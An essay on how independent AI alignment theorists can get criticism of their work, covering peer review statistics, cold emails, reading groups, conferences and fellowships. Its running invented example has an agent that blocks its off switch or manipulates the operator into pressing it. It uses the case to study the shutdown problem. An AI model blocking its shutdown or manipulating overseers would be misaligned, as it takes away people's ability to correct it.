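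Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the earlier test, which they had run in 2014 with 166 papers. They used a statistical model to split each score into the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's private opinion of that paper. After they corrected for harshness and generosity, shared quality and private opinion contributed about equally to the scores. Seven years after the test, accepted papers' scores had no detectable correlation with their citation counts, but among the rejected papers they could trace, lower scores went with fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones, though citations are an imperfect measure of merit.

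In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau reaches a similar conclusion from 52 published experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies. He thinks peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at ranking good ones, and he rejects the claim that it is highly ineffective. He expects even well-qualified reviewers to disagree most about work at the frontier, because they have to compare new work with existing knowledge.

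A low score from a conference reviewer is more informative than a low score on LessWrong because the conference assigned someone to read the paper. A LessWrong post with 3 karma may have disappointed a hundred readers or reached only five. A high score carries some weight in both places, but it doesn't reliably show which of two respectable pieces of work is better. Authors aren't much more reliable about their own papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that about a third of NeurIPS authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected thought the rejected paper was better. Co-authors also disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time.

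### How much to conclude from a score of 23

An invented example shows roughly how far karma should move an author's opinion. Suppose that 10% of alignment theory posts are strong, meaning that an expert who spent a day on one would recommend it. Half of the strong posts get more than 20 karma, and so does a fifth of the rest. Out of 100 posts:

| | More than 20 karma | 20 or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
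| Strong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not strong | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Of the 23 posts above 20 karma, five are strong, so such a post has about a 22% chance of being strong. This is more than twice the 10% that the author started with, but the post is still probably not strong. The other five strong posts are among the 77 with 20 karma or less, where the chance is about 6.5%.

The result depends heavily on how many weaker posts pass 20 karma. If only a twentieth of them did, there would be 4.5 weaker posts alongside the five strong ones, and a post above 20 would have about a 53% chance of being strong. Nobody has measured these rates for alignment theory, so 22% isn't an estimate for any real post.

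The same calculation works for posts that get no comments. Suppose that 40% of the 10 strong posts get none, compared with 60% of the 90 others. Then 4 strong posts and 54 others have no comments, and the probability that a post without comments is strong is 4/58, or about 7%. For a post with at least one comment, it is 6/42, or about 14%. If strong posts went without comments as often as the others, perhaps because fewer people can follow them, a lack of comments would leave the probability at 10%.

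Votes and comments both depend on how many people saw a post, and each new comment brings more readers, so counting them as separate evidence of quality exaggerates what the author knows. For example, if karma and comments were unrelated among strong posts, and also among the rest, two strong posts and about 11 others would be in the same position as a post with 23 karma and no comments, and the probability that such a post is strong would be about 16%.

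None of these probabilities is high or low enough to settle whether to continue the project. A single comment with a correct counterexample can settle more than all of them, because the author can check it.

### Sorting the comments

Authors tend to misjudge criticism in predictable ways. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked participants in NeurIPS 2022 to rate the quality of reviews. In a randomised experiment, they padded ten reviews by repeating the headings, the reviewer's own summary and the paper's abstract, which increased the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding any new criticism. Each of 458 people rated either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. People also gave the padded versions higher marks for understanding the paper.

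Goldberg and colleagues also looked at how authors rated reviews of their own papers. They matched 418 pairs of reviews that other people had rated about equally, with one review in each pair recommending acceptance and the other rejection. Authors rated the favourable reviews 4.65 on average and the unfavourable ones 3.24. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the reviews may have differed in ways the matching missed, but the gap is large. An author reading comments on a post will probably give too much weight to long, friendly ones and too little to short, hostile ones.

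One precaution is to copy the comments into a document without names or scores, wait a day, and then rewrite each comment as one sentence per claim. This removes the padding and most of the rudeness. Comments that only say "great post" can be deleted.

The author can then sort the claims into four kinds. These comments on the shutdown post are invented:

| Kind | Comment | How to check | What to change |
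|---|---|---|---|
| Error found | "You say the agent will take any shortcut past the switch. If the shortcut is worth 9, it won't." | Redo the example with 9 in place of 11 | Correct the claim now |
| Misunderstanding | "How can it still get 11 if someone switches it off halfway?" | Find the sentence that should have answered this | Add or rewrite the explanation |
| Rejected premise | "Trained systems don't maximise a fixed utility." | Ask whether the example works if they did | State the premise earlier, or defend it separately |
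| Taste | "I'd have used a robot in a corridor instead of policies A and B." | Ask whether a new reader would follow it better | Change it only if this is cheap |

The author should test every claim for an error before considering the other three kinds. Checking first makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome objection as a matter of taste or a misunderstanding by the commenter. The first commenter is right. If the shortcut is worth only 9, the agent prefers policy A, which is worth 10, and the operator can reach the switch. The example still works because it needs only one case in which the agent blocks the operator, but the sentence about "any shortcut" was false. If the comment had shown that policy B violates the definition of indifference, the whole example would have failed, and the author should have said so at the top of the post.

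If a post claims to be new, a comment linking to earlier work should be grouped with the comments that point out errors. The author should read the earlier work before replying, since it may share only a name with the post's idea. If it contains the same example, the post needs a citation, and the author should decide whether there is anything left to do based on what the earlier work concluded.

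The author can identify a misunderstanding by explaining the point in a reply and seeing whether the objection goes away. The second commenter may not know that in utility indifference the designers adjust the agent's utility to compensate it for any utility it would lose from a press. If explaining this answers the question, the post needed a sentence about it. If the commenter replies that the adjustment would give the agent some other bad incentive, the author has to check that new claim for an error like any other. One misreading by a hurried reader may not matter much, but the author should rewrite a sentence that two careful readers misread.

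Someone who rejects a premise hasn't found a mistake in the reasoning, so the author can ask whether they would accept the example if the premise were granted. If they say yes, they have checked some of the details and dispute only their importance. Otherwise, they may have a second, more specific objection, which could be more useful than the first.

Votes on comments help with some of these decisions. If a complaint about the wording has 15 agreement votes, many readers probably share it, and a small change will help them all. Votes also help the author judge how widely readers reject a premise. They shouldn't affect the decision about a possible error, because a counterexample can be correct even with a score of −4. Gwern's planted comments suggest that voters downvote thinly argued criticism, so a brief objection with a negative score deserves a second look.

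When two commenters disagree about an error, the author should work through both arguments rather than settle on a compromise. If calculation can't settle either argument, the author can ask each commenter for a case that would change their mind. If the commenters disagree about importance, the author may only be able to record who thinks what, since even assigned reviewers at NeurIPS shared only about half of their judgement.

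After correcting an error, the author should reply to whoever found it, quote the new sentence and ask whether it fixes the problem. That person already understood the post well enough to find the mistake, so they can check the correction much faster than a new reader could.

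## Asking researchers directly for a review

Suppose none of the four comments on the shutdown post answers its closing questions about the definition of utility indifference and possible fixes. A few researchers could probably answer them immediately but may never have opened the post. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* recommends writing to such people, and if Rohin Shah's estimates hold for others, a private reply takes them a fraction of the effort of a public one.

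### Whom to ask

The first candidates are researchers the draft cites. A researcher whose definition the draft uses can tell whether the author has used it correctly, and one whose claim the draft contradicts has a reason to check whether the contradiction is real.

The author can find more candidates by searching LessWrong for recent posts about shutdown and reading the comments. Someone who argued about off switches last month can probably answer from memory, while a researcher who last wrote about them ten years ago may have to reread their own paper first. The commenter who caught the mistake about "any shortcut" is an even better choice because they have already worked through the example.

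That commenter is also no longer a stranger, which seems to matter a great deal. In *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026) analysed 377 emails in which their team had asked brain-imaging researchers for missing results or clarifications about their papers. The odds of a reply were about eight times as high when someone on the team knew the recipient. If strangers answered half the time, acquaintances would have answered almost 90% of the time. The team didn't choose its acquaintances at random, so knowing someone may not explain the whole difference, and exchanging a few comments with a researcher doesn't amount to knowing them in this sense. But a theorist working alone can start such an exchange by leaving useful comments on a researcher's posts for a month or two before asking for anything.

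Famous people get the most requests, so it is a mistake to write only to them. A doctoral student who has just reviewed the literature on shutdown may be better able than a well-known professor to say who has tried an idea and why they dropped it. Newcomers often need this help. Jozdien, commenting on a post of advice for independent researchers, recalled lacking the context to recognise what was new. Junior academics may also care less about the sender's institution. Times Higher Education's *Academics far more likely to reply to elite university students* describes a study, apparently of Chinese universities, in which full professors favoured students from elite universities more than associate professors and lecturers did.

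Academics in the neighbouring mathematics belong on the list too, because they can check a step without having any opinion about AI. Each person should get one question that suits what they know:

| Reader | Question |
|---|---|
| Author of a paper on utility indifference | Does this agent meet your definition, or have I dropped a condition that would exclude it? |
| Recent commenter on shutdown | Would you say that an agent choosing policy B is resisting shutdown? |
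| Doctoral student in agent foundations | Who has tried to stop an indifferent agent from blocking its switch by accident? |
| Lecturer in probability | Is the averaging step valid whenever the chance of a press is strictly between 0 and 1? |
| Researcher who doubts that AI systems have fixed utilities | Could the same accident happen in a system without one? |

### The request

The message should explain who is writing and why to this person, state the claim in two sentences, and ask the one question. It should also name the page to read, estimate how long that will take, and make it easy to decline. To the author of the paper on utility indifference, it might read:

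> Subject: Does this agent meet your definition of indifference?
>
> Dear Dr Brandt,
>
> I'm a programmer who works on AI shutdown in the evenings. I'm writing to you because my example uses the definition of utility indifference from your paper.
>
> I claim that an indifferent agent can still block its own off switch by accident. In the example, it takes a slightly better route that happens to cut the chance of a press from 50% to 1%.
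>
> Does this agent meet your definition, or have I dropped a condition that would exclude it?
>
> The example is the first half-page of the linked post and should take about ten minutes to check. One line in reply would be plenty. If you're busy, please ignore this, or send me the name of someone else I could ask.
>
> Thank you,
> Anna Weiss

Schaeffer (2023), in *Advice on Sending Cold Emails*, limits the email to three sentences, one each for who the sender is, why they chose this recipient, and a concrete request. The sample email is longer because the recipient has to see the claim before deciding whether to look at it.

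In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn (2022) instead recommends sending a friendly message first, and the document only to people who agree to look at it. That is polite for the two- or three-page project plan he has in mind, but replying to such a message takes nearly as long as reading a half-page example. He also recommends first asking a more senior person whether the project is worthwhile and feasible. This makes sense before the work has begun, when the answer could save months. Once there is a draft, a question about a definition is easier to answer than one about the project's worth, and the answer is easier to check.

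Here is the kind of message that usually fails:

> Dear Professor,
>
> I am an independent researcher and have developed Shutdown Neutrality Theory, a new framework that solves the shutdown problem. I attach my 20-page manuscript. I would be honoured to hear your thoughts, and would welcome a call about a possible collaboration.

The sender could have addressed this message to anyone. The recipient would have to read 20 pages to find out whether they had any thoughts, and the claim is so large that most experts will assume it is false. The message also resembles those people send after a chatbot has convinced them that they have made a breakthrough. Mentioning collaboration further discourages a reply, because a busy person may expect even a short, kind answer to lead to a request for a call. For the same reason, the author shouldn't ask in a first message for the endorsement that new authors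 may need to post on arXiv.

### What recipients say they answer

The machine-learning researcher Eugene Vinitsky gives generic messages "approximately zero chance" of a response. Good messages make him think he is one of the few people who could answer. His half-joking formula is that the required specificity equals one divided by how established the sender is. By that formula, a message from an unaffiliated theorist with no publications would need to be very specific.

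Academics in other fields say much the same. The engineer who wrote AcademicTransfer's *How to cold email a professor for information* almost always replies to strangers once it's clear what the message is about. They typically ask how the engineer calculated something in a paper, or whether a method would work on a different structural element. The question to Dr Brandt is similar, since it asks how a published definition applies to a new case. The Thesis Whisperer's *Cold call emailing* (2021) lists help or feedback on a current project among the ordinary reasons for writing to an unknown academic. However, its author was surprised by how many academics, when asked about such emails, complained about inappropriate ones.

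Credentials matter less than senders may fear, as long as the ones they mention are relevant to the recipient. *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, written for people attending Effective Altruism Global conferences, suggests one or two sentences of background, fitted to the recipient. For example, having worked with a particular researcher on the internals of AI models would impress someone in that field but not a molecular biologist. A theorist who has worked with nobody can still show that they have read the recipient's paper carefully.

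There is less evidence that the exact wording matters. In *Care to share?*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck (2023) asked 1,206 social science authors for their analysis code and randomly varied the email. Appealing to altruism, open-science principles or the prospect of a citation made no detectable difference, nor did telling recipients that they needn't tidy the code. Only the general framing had an effect. People shared more often when the email mentioned the replication crisis than when it mentioned improving social science. But every version asked for one specific thing that the recipient was well placed to provide, so the experiment doesn't show that a vague request would have done as well. It does suggest that the tone isn't worth much of an author's time, and that saying a review will take "about ten minutes" may not persuade many people who would otherwise decline.

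People who can't get feedback sometimes haven't given readers anything to respond to. In *How to find AI alignment researchers to collaborate with?*, an AI researcher who worked on alignment as a hobby wrote that they had no time to write conference papers, and found it "perverse" that this kept them from getting proper feedback on their new ideas. They asked how to reach someone willing to talk but didn't describe any of the ideas, so one reply could only point them to an online course.

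A computer science student kept a public study journal on LessWrong, but an adviser couldn't see any work in a form that people could comment on. The student had written a paper but forgotten to mention it, and had buried a request for comments on another document inside a longer text. The student had also exchanged emails with researchers whose papers inspired the work, but probably hadn't stressed wanting criticism. The student found asking for feedback exhausting, as many people would. Writing one short message a day is easier than setting aside a weekend to write them all.

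### How often strangers reply

Requests about the recipient's own published work do fairly well. Of the 377 requests that Müller and colleagues analysed, 52% received an answer and 29% produced something useful. Krähmer and colleagues received replies to 59.2% of the 1,111 emails that reached an author, and 37.5% of those authors supplied their code. Both teams wrote from institutional addresses and sent reminders, and the recipients often only had to find a file.

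Broader requests get fewer answers. Vinitsky estimates that about 10% of his cold emails got a response early in his career and about 25% do now. He writes mostly to understand a paper better or to start a project, which is closer to what a theorist wants. When Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, invited researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences to paid interviews, usually fewer than 5% replied. That figure is from memory, and the invitation didn't mention AI safety, but it shows that offering money doesn't guarantee a response.

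People who haven't asked strangers for help by email greatly overestimate how many will agree. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 45 people each asked ten strangers to fill in a survey without pay. They expected half to agree, whether they asked in person or by email. More than 70% agreed in person, and 2% by email. Few theorists can ask the researcher they need in person, so they should plan for getting no reply.

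Nobody seems to have measured the reply rate for unaffiliated theorists. Assume that one request in five gets an answer, and that the recipients decide independently. The chance that all eight of eight separate requests fail is then 0.8⁸, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of at least one reply. The result changes quickly with the assumption:

| Share of requests answered | Chance of at least one reply from eight | Requests needed for an 83% chance |
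|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 35 |
| 10% | 57% | 17 |
| 20% | 83% | 8 |
| 25% | 90% | 7 |

If one request in five gets a reply and half of the replies contain useful criticism, eight requests have a 57% chance of producing any. That figure assumes the recipients decide independently, but a confusing subject line would put all eight off. The author should therefore send three or four requests first and reread the message before sending the rest. Even when one request in five gets a reply, three requests will all go unanswered about half the time, so the first few failures are almost no evidence of the draft's quality.

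Some senders are less likely to get a reply for reasons unrelated to their work. For *What Happens Before?*, Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2015) sent 6,548 professors at leading US universities messages from invented prospective students who wanted to discuss research. The messages were identical except for the names. Professors were significantly more responsive to names that suggested white men than to all other names combined, especially in higher-paid disciplines and at private universities. Vinitsky acknowledges that his name probably helped him, so his rates may be too optimistic for other people.

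The effect of having no affiliation is less clear. Krähmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 200 authors, in which it made little difference whether a request came from Columbia University or the University of Warsaw, or whether the sender was identified as an assistant professor. But every sender in that experiment had a university affiliation. A theorist without one can at least link to a post or profile, so the recipient can see in half a minute what kind of work they do.

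### Sending and following up

Each person should get a separate message, because in experiments on email requests, people were less likely to respond when they could see that the sender had asked many others. A current address also matters. Krähmer and colleagues saw 18.3% of their first emails bounce, and Müller and colleagues found that the odds of a reply were less than half as high when they used the address printed in the paper. The researcher's current web page is worth checking for an address, and it may also list office hours, an offer to read drafts, or a request not to send any. A LessWrong message avoids the problem of outdated addresses if the person still uses the site.

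Advice on reminders varies with what the sender wants. The Stanford Alumni Association's *Cold contacting an alum*, a guide for people seeking career advice, recommends waiting a week, sending one follow-up that asks for 15 minutes or a referral, and then moving on. Researchers collecting data are more persistent. Krähmer and colleagues, for example, sent up to three reminders, two weeks apart. In the brain-imaging study, requests with reminders were less likely to get an answer, but this doesn't show that reminders put people off, because the team sent them mainly to people who had already failed to reply.

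A theorist is asking for a favour, so one reminder after about two weeks is enough. *Short email with attachment versus long email without attachment when contacting authors* describes a trial in which reminders added a few lines above the original message, so the recipient didn't have to search for it. For the specimen, those lines could be: "In case this got buried, my question is whether the agent below meets your definition. If you'd rather not look at it, is there a student or colleague I could ask?" After that, the theorist should leave the person alone. Vinitsky reassures nervous senders that people forget the emails they ignore, and hold one against the sender only if it was rude or if the sender gets angry about getting no reply.

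### Something in return

An unaffiliated theorist can offer an established researcher evidence of careful reading, which even well-known authors rarely get. For example, the theorist can publish a short summary of the researcher's paper, with a question about the part they understood least. The researcher can correct the summary quickly and may later refer other people to it.

A writer can also offer a researcher a correction to their own work. The shutdown draft's author knows to look for policies that make a press impossible, and may find the same gap in a researcher's paper. They might write, "The equation on page 7 conditions on a press, but the second policy in your example makes a press impossible. Have I misread it?" They should check the point twice, send it privately and phrase it as a question, since they may have misread the paper. The message also shouldn't suggest that the researcher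 owes them ten minutes of review in return, since the researcher will remember who found the mistake anyway.

People at a similar stage can explicitly agree to review each other's work. *What should I do with my machine learning research idea*, from a collection of answers about AI safety, suggests "feedback swaps" between people with similar topics, in which each takes the time to understand the other's research. Neither is likely to know the whole literature, but each can find a definition that fails. A swap also suits a longer draft, which would be too much to ask a stranger to read for nothing in return.

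### From one reply to an exchange

Suppose Dr Brandt answers, "Yes, it meets the definition. Have you tried giving the agent a bonus when the operator presses?" It is better for the author to spend an evening trying the suggestion than to write back at once to thank her and ask whether she thinks it would work.

Suppose the bonus is 3. Policy A, under which the operator presses half the time, is now worth 10 + 3 × 0.5 = 11.5. Policy B, the shortcut that blocks the switch, is worth 11 + 3 × 0.01 = 11.03. If these are the only two policies, the agent prefers A and the bonus seems to solve the problem. But suppose there is also a policy C, under which the agent stops working and talks the operator into pressing. C is worth only 9 without the bonus but 9 + 3 × 1 = 12 with it, so the agent now prefers C to both A and B. The bonus stops the agent from blocking the switch by accident, but it also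 gives the agent a reason to get itself switched off.

The second message can report these three numbers in four lines and ask whether Dr Brandt had a different kind of bonus in mind. She can see that her suggestion led to some work and that answering again will take no longer than it did the first time. If she replies, she will already know the example, so the author can ask in a few weeks whether she would look at a full page. If the result gets into the post, the author should thank her there, after asking whether she wants to be named.

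Hobbhahn points out that people who have no time may suggest someone who does. The author can then open the next message with "Dr Brandt suggested I ask you", which is a good reason for writing.

When a reviewer's objection seems wrong, the author can reasonably reply once with a clearer explanation. A third message defending the same point turns a favour into a debate that the reviewer can end only by giving in or not replying, and the author would learn nothing from either. An author who still disagrees can thank the reviewer, write down the objection in its strongest form and ask someone else about it.

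### Verdicts and politeness

Researchers asked for a verdict on a whole theory will often give their view of the field instead. In a comment under *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt, who had worked on those problems for about ten years, imagined trying to reach the moon with the technology of ancient Greece and compared most agent foundations to "mathematicians screwing around". On this view the work is healthy and will eventually build towards something like calculus, but it takes a really long time. A request for a verdict on the shutdown post would probably get this answer whatever the post contained. The same reviewer might find a mistake in the post's example within minutes if asked to look for one.

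Researchers disagree about how much weight newcomers should give such judgements. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, by a doctoral student in AI governance, argues that 80–100% of beginners' project ideas are bad and that beginners should follow senior people's interest. One commenter objected that the best early work in AI safety seemed to come from people who ignored authority. Another replied that most junior ideas really are bad, largely because beginners don't know the existing work or have misunderstood the field's goal. tsvibt recommends studying what others have learned while deferring to them as little as possible, especially on the background questions that determine what to work on.

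These positions are closer than they sound. An author can learn from a reviewer that the same example appeared years ago, even if the author doesn't share the reviewer's opinion of agents with fixed utilities.

Praise is harder to interpret than criticism. Someone who promotes a single idea may get only "minor, polite interest", according to *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*. It recommends listing at least ten ideas and asking a senior person to pick the best few, which they can do honestly without insulting anyone. The shutdown post's author could do this with possible next steps, such as a better bonus, agents unsure of their utility, or a search for the same accident in trained systems.

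People who are really interested tend to act on it. In one of the essay's examples, a colleague interrupted a routine round of updates to call a point interesting and original, and a senior researcher then helped write the paper. But a lukewarm response isn't final. The essay's author also describes an idea that colleagues showed little enthusiasm for until they saw the first draft.

People who answer strangers may also be kinder than average. Gates thought the few who replied tended to be friendly, sociable people with time to spare. If one of them writes "Very interesting, nice work!", the author can ask, "May I say in the post that you checked the example and found no error?" Someone who only skimmed it will usually say so.

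## Reading groups, calls and workshops

Members of a group that meets regularly learn the author's terms once and can spend later meetings on what has changed, just as Dr Brandt could answer the author's second message quickly because she already knew the example. They can also interrupt to ask what a number means before building an argument on it, whereas someone who emails an objection may have misread the number. Members who remember the previous version may also notice that the new one breaks one of its assumptions.

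Reading groups take time. In a group of four that meets every two weeks for 90 minutes to discuss one member's draft, the other three might each spend half an hour reading it beforehand. After eight weeks, each member would have spent 7.5 hours on the group, including 1.5 on their own draft, and would have received two hours of attention from each of the three readers. Asking for comments by email takes less time, but people may not reply.

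Members also need time to understand one another. The organiser of Dovetail, an agent foundations fellowship, found that new people needed about three months (*Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*). They had to learn much of a field, so a group that only reads its members' drafts should need less time.

Regular critics may come to share the author's blind spots, or share them from the start. Dovetail's organiser received 14 applications for that round and took three new fellows, plus one from an earlier project. The reasons for rejection included research interests too far from the organiser's and mathematics too advanced for the organiser to help with. These criteria are sensible for choosing people to supervise, but they exclude the applicants most likely to question the choice of problem or find a mistake in the organiser's proofs.

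### Calls and discussion days

Vanessa Kosoy raised a post of hers that had received no comments on a weekly one-hour call. *[Weekly Event] Alignment Researcher Coffee Time (in Walled Garden)* reserved the call by default for Alignment Forum members and their guests, so that nobody would have to explain the basics of AI risk every Monday. It also welcomed anyone who had read some of the forum's posts and was starting to form a picture of the field. There was usually no presentation, and nobody had to come every week. A call like this is good for finding out whether an idea sounds familiar, but participants can't check a proof they haven't read. There is no recent confirmation that the Monday call still runs.

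AI Safety Support, a small organisation that helped people enter the field, ran something closer to a feedback scheme. Its online *Discussion Days*, which began in June 2020, were open to anyone. Participants proposed topics, voted on them and talked in groups of three to five. Speakers could have about an hour and a half, with 30 to 45 minutes for the talk and the rest for questions. The organisers told them to make the session useful to themselves, for instance by presenting something they wanted feedback on, and not to worry if part of the audience got lost. Kosoy was among the speakers. The September 2020 session would have suited the shutdown draft, since one talk touched on off switches and another on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

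The evidence on what participants gained is thin. AI Safety Support's *Past Events* has 21 quotations from attendees of these days and similar events, all chosen by the organisers. Only two clearly mention receiving feedback on the attendee's own ideas or writing, and one of those also mentions an offer to comment on drafts. The others are mostly about meeting people, finding things to read and feeling motivated. Meeting someone who later critiques your work is valuable, but *Past Events* doesn't report how often that happened.

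AI Safety Support closed in July 2023, according to *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, and the Discussion Days page now lists no future dates. In the comments under *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, JJ, who ran it, confirmed both burnout and a lack of funds. The money ran out while an application to a grant fund was pending. A donor who could have paid for another year hesitated because the fund hadn't decided, and JJ learned too late that the fund was also short of money. JJ said the organisation's alignment Slack could continue but needed someone to take it over.

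### Reading groups and chat servers

Online reading groups are easier to join than a researchers' call. AISafety.com's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, which also covers online groups, listed the AISafety.com Reading Group as active in spring 2026. The group meets every two weeks to discuss papers and essays, and organises through a Discord server. AI-Plans' *Weekly AI Alignment Paper Reading Groups* offered ten weeks of 90-minute sessions on Discord, with a track on agent foundations.

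Members of these groups mostly criticize other people's papers, so an author who wants criticism of their own work usually has to offer to present it. The *AI Safety Evals Reading Group*, which had meetings scheduled in August 2026, lets anyone who attends volunteer to present a paper. It focuses on testing AI systems, so it would be a poor audience for a theorem about shutdown. A reading group is also a good place to find a critic, because after a few meetings an author knows who reads definitions carefully.

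Theorists who want to read mathematics together can use *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, which provides recorded lectures, homework and notes. The lectures prepare people for the learning-theoretic agenda, the research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism. Group members who solve the same problems will learn whose mathematical judgement they can rely on.

Dovetail's fellows arranged joint readings of papers and a textbook without being told to. Their organiser also set up a small Discord server and invited outside researchers, who gave the fellows some feedback. The server became busy enough that the organiser stopped following every conversation. An author can do the same with little effort by inviting two or three researchers to a server where a few people are already active.

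### Conferences

ILIAD is a conference on alignment with a mathematical focus. The first, in 2024, drew about 120 people and led to the reviewed *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025). The organisation that runs it, also called Iliad, planned for more than 100 people in 2025 and announced that it expected 150 to 200 in August 2026. Participants propose and lead their own sessions, so anyone admitted can hold one without an accepted paper. The shutdown draft's author might call theirs "Find a bonus that works" and put the example on a whiteboard.

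A smaller meeting may suit a specialised draft better. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced a five-day agent foundations conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. With so few people, an author could probably speak to everyone there who knows the subject. Nobody seems to have published a survey of what participants got from either conference. Because the meeting is short, an author should find two people before leaving who agree to read the next version.

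### Courses and fellowships

The Iliad Intensive is a full-time course of three or four weeks. According to Iliad, the April 2026 course in London covered one topic a day, including agent foundations, through lectures, exercises and small-group discussions. Participants spend up to eight hours a day with people who can do the mathematics, any of whom might later join a critique group, but the course itself won't get a draft reviewed.

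Mentored programmes come closer to supplying colleagues. Iliad says doing very well in the Intensive can lead to a place on its research fellowship, where participants work on their own projects with a mentor. Kosoy has taken researchers through a track in the PIBBSS fellowship. Dovetail offers its fellows regular meetings and one-to-one mentoring, and is open to people ranging from undergraduates with strong mathematics to postdoctoral researchers, according to *Research Fellowship (2026)*.

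Having a mentor doesn't guarantee close criticism. In the retrospective's round, the four fellows each chose a different project, and the organiser couldn't keep up with the technical details of all four. The weekly meetings were mostly check-ins, too brief for the fellows to follow one another's work. The organiser regretted not asking them to present their projects after a few weeks, and thought some would have been just as happy working together.

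That round's public output was four explanations of existing work, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, from about 1,000 paid hours. Anonymous feedback was almost entirely positive. The organiser warned against giving such signals much weight, having repeatedly seen other people attract funding and followers that the organiser thought they didn't deserve. Dovetail has since made presentations more prominent. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* announced Zoom talks by fellows in January and February 2026 that were open to everyone, so an outsider could ask questions and meet the fellows without getting a place in the fellowship.

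Other programmes are for people at an earlier stage. The *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, a free month near Prague in spring 2026, had mentors and asked participants to teach each other. The *Moonshot Alignment Program*, which ran for five weeks in 2025 and had a track in agent foundations theory, promised personal feedback to its first 300 applicants. This would have covered only their applications, but it might still have shown them what their plans lacked.

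Several Iliad programmes take place at LISA, a London office shared by AI safety researchers. Participants get desks there, and those on the April Intensive also had lunch and dinner together, so people could ask about each other's work without arranging a meeting. An author who can't get a place on one could work beside another theorist one day a week and spend the last half-hour discussing whatever either of them is stuck on.

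| | Who gets in | Money | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD conference | By application | Free ticket, travel help according to need | The 2026 conference was scheduled for 3–7 August |
| Iliad Intensive | 16 of 40 applicants in April, chosen mainly for mathematics | $5,000 towards travel and housing | Iliad scheduled courses for October and November; applications have closed |
| Iliad Fellowship | By application | Fully funded | Iliad takes applications until 19 October for a 14-week cohort starting in December |
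| Dovetail fellowship | UK-based applicants in 2026 | Paid $25 an hour in the early round | The 2026 round was due to start by 1 June |

The April Intensive may have been easier to get into than its subject suggests. An organiser told someone who had taken courses in calculus and probability, and had taught themselves some algebra and analysis, that they would probably have got in, though the standard could rise. A fellowship application takes about ten minutes, so applying is worthwhile even with modest chances.

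### Starting a group of three to five

People who can't leave a job for a month can start their own group. The best recruits are people who have already given good criticism, such as the commenter who caught the mistake about "any shortcut" or a careful member of a reading group. Their strengths should differ. The shutdown draft's author, for example, needs someone who can check the probability, someone who knows the literature, and ideally someone who doubts that agents with fixed utilities are worth studying.

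It is easier to agree to eight meetings than to an open-ended commitment. Each meeting should deal with one draft:

1. Three days before, the author sends at most three pages and one question. If the draft is a revision, the author marks what has changed.
2. The meeting opens with ten minutes of silent reading, for those who forgot.
3. Someone other than the author states the main claim. The author doesn't correct them until they have finished.
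4. One member, a different one each time, argues that the claim is false, whatever they really think of it.
5. Another member writes down every objection and what would answer it.
6. The next time the group discusses that draft, it starts with the objections that are still open.

Appointing an opponent matters most when members like each other. Someone who thinks a friend's definition is pointless may keep quiet, but can comfortably say so when it's their turn to argue against it. The written record also lets members check whether the author is answering objections.

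### One session on the shutdown draft

Suppose the author brings a page about Dr Brandt's suggestion to give the agent a bonus when the operator presses the switch. The author claims that no bonus will make the agent choose policy A (leave the switch alone) over both policy B (block the operator's way) and policy C (talk the operator into pressing it).

The member who restates the claim objects to policy C because the author's earlier draft excluded every policy that makes a press impossible or certain, and C makes a press certain. A newcomer who had read only the new page would have had no reason to object.

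The repair is to let the operator refuse 1% of the time. With a bonus of b, the policies are then worth:

- A: 10 + 0.5b
- B: 11 + 0.01b
- C: 9 + 0.99b

A beats B only if 0.49b is more than 1 and beats C only if it is less than 1, so no bonus b lets A beat both. All three policies tie when b is about 2.04. With a smaller bonus, the agent blocks the switch, and with a larger one, it talks the operator into pressing it. The author's claim holds for these numbers.

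Then the opponent changes the value of C from 9 to 8. With a bonus of 3, A is worth 11.5, B 11.03 and C 10.97, so the agent chooses A. The claim that no bonus ever works is false, and the author has to say that in some cases none does. Someone asks why the designers don't pay the agent for keeping the switch within reach instead of paying it when the operator presses. Nobody knows. The record for the evening is short:

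| Objection | Answer | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy C breaks the rule about certain presses | Change its chance of a press to 99% | Yes |
| A bonus of 3 works if C is worth 8 | Claim only that some cases have no suitable bonus | Yes |
| Pay for keeping the switch within reach | Search for earlier attempts, then try it on A, B and C | No |
| Real systems may not maximise a fixed utility | Ask someone who believes this to attend | No |

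### When a group stops finding mistakes

Many groups spend the whole meeting on the reading and never get to their members' own work. In *Mapping Out Alignment*, a small weekly group noted that it hadn't had enough time to discuss its members' models. A group can avoid this by discussing a member's draft before the published paper, or by leaving the paper for another day. If people arrive without having read anything, the group can use the template in *Advanced Reading Group*, which sets aside about 45 minutes of a 90-minute meeting for reading.

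Shared assumptions are harder to notice because meetings seem to go well. If notes from five sessions show objections to steps and wording but none to the choice of problem, either the problem is unusually well chosen or everyone in the group likes it. The group should then invite a sceptic to one session and send them the claim without the group's earlier discussion. Swapping one draft with another group takes about as much effort.

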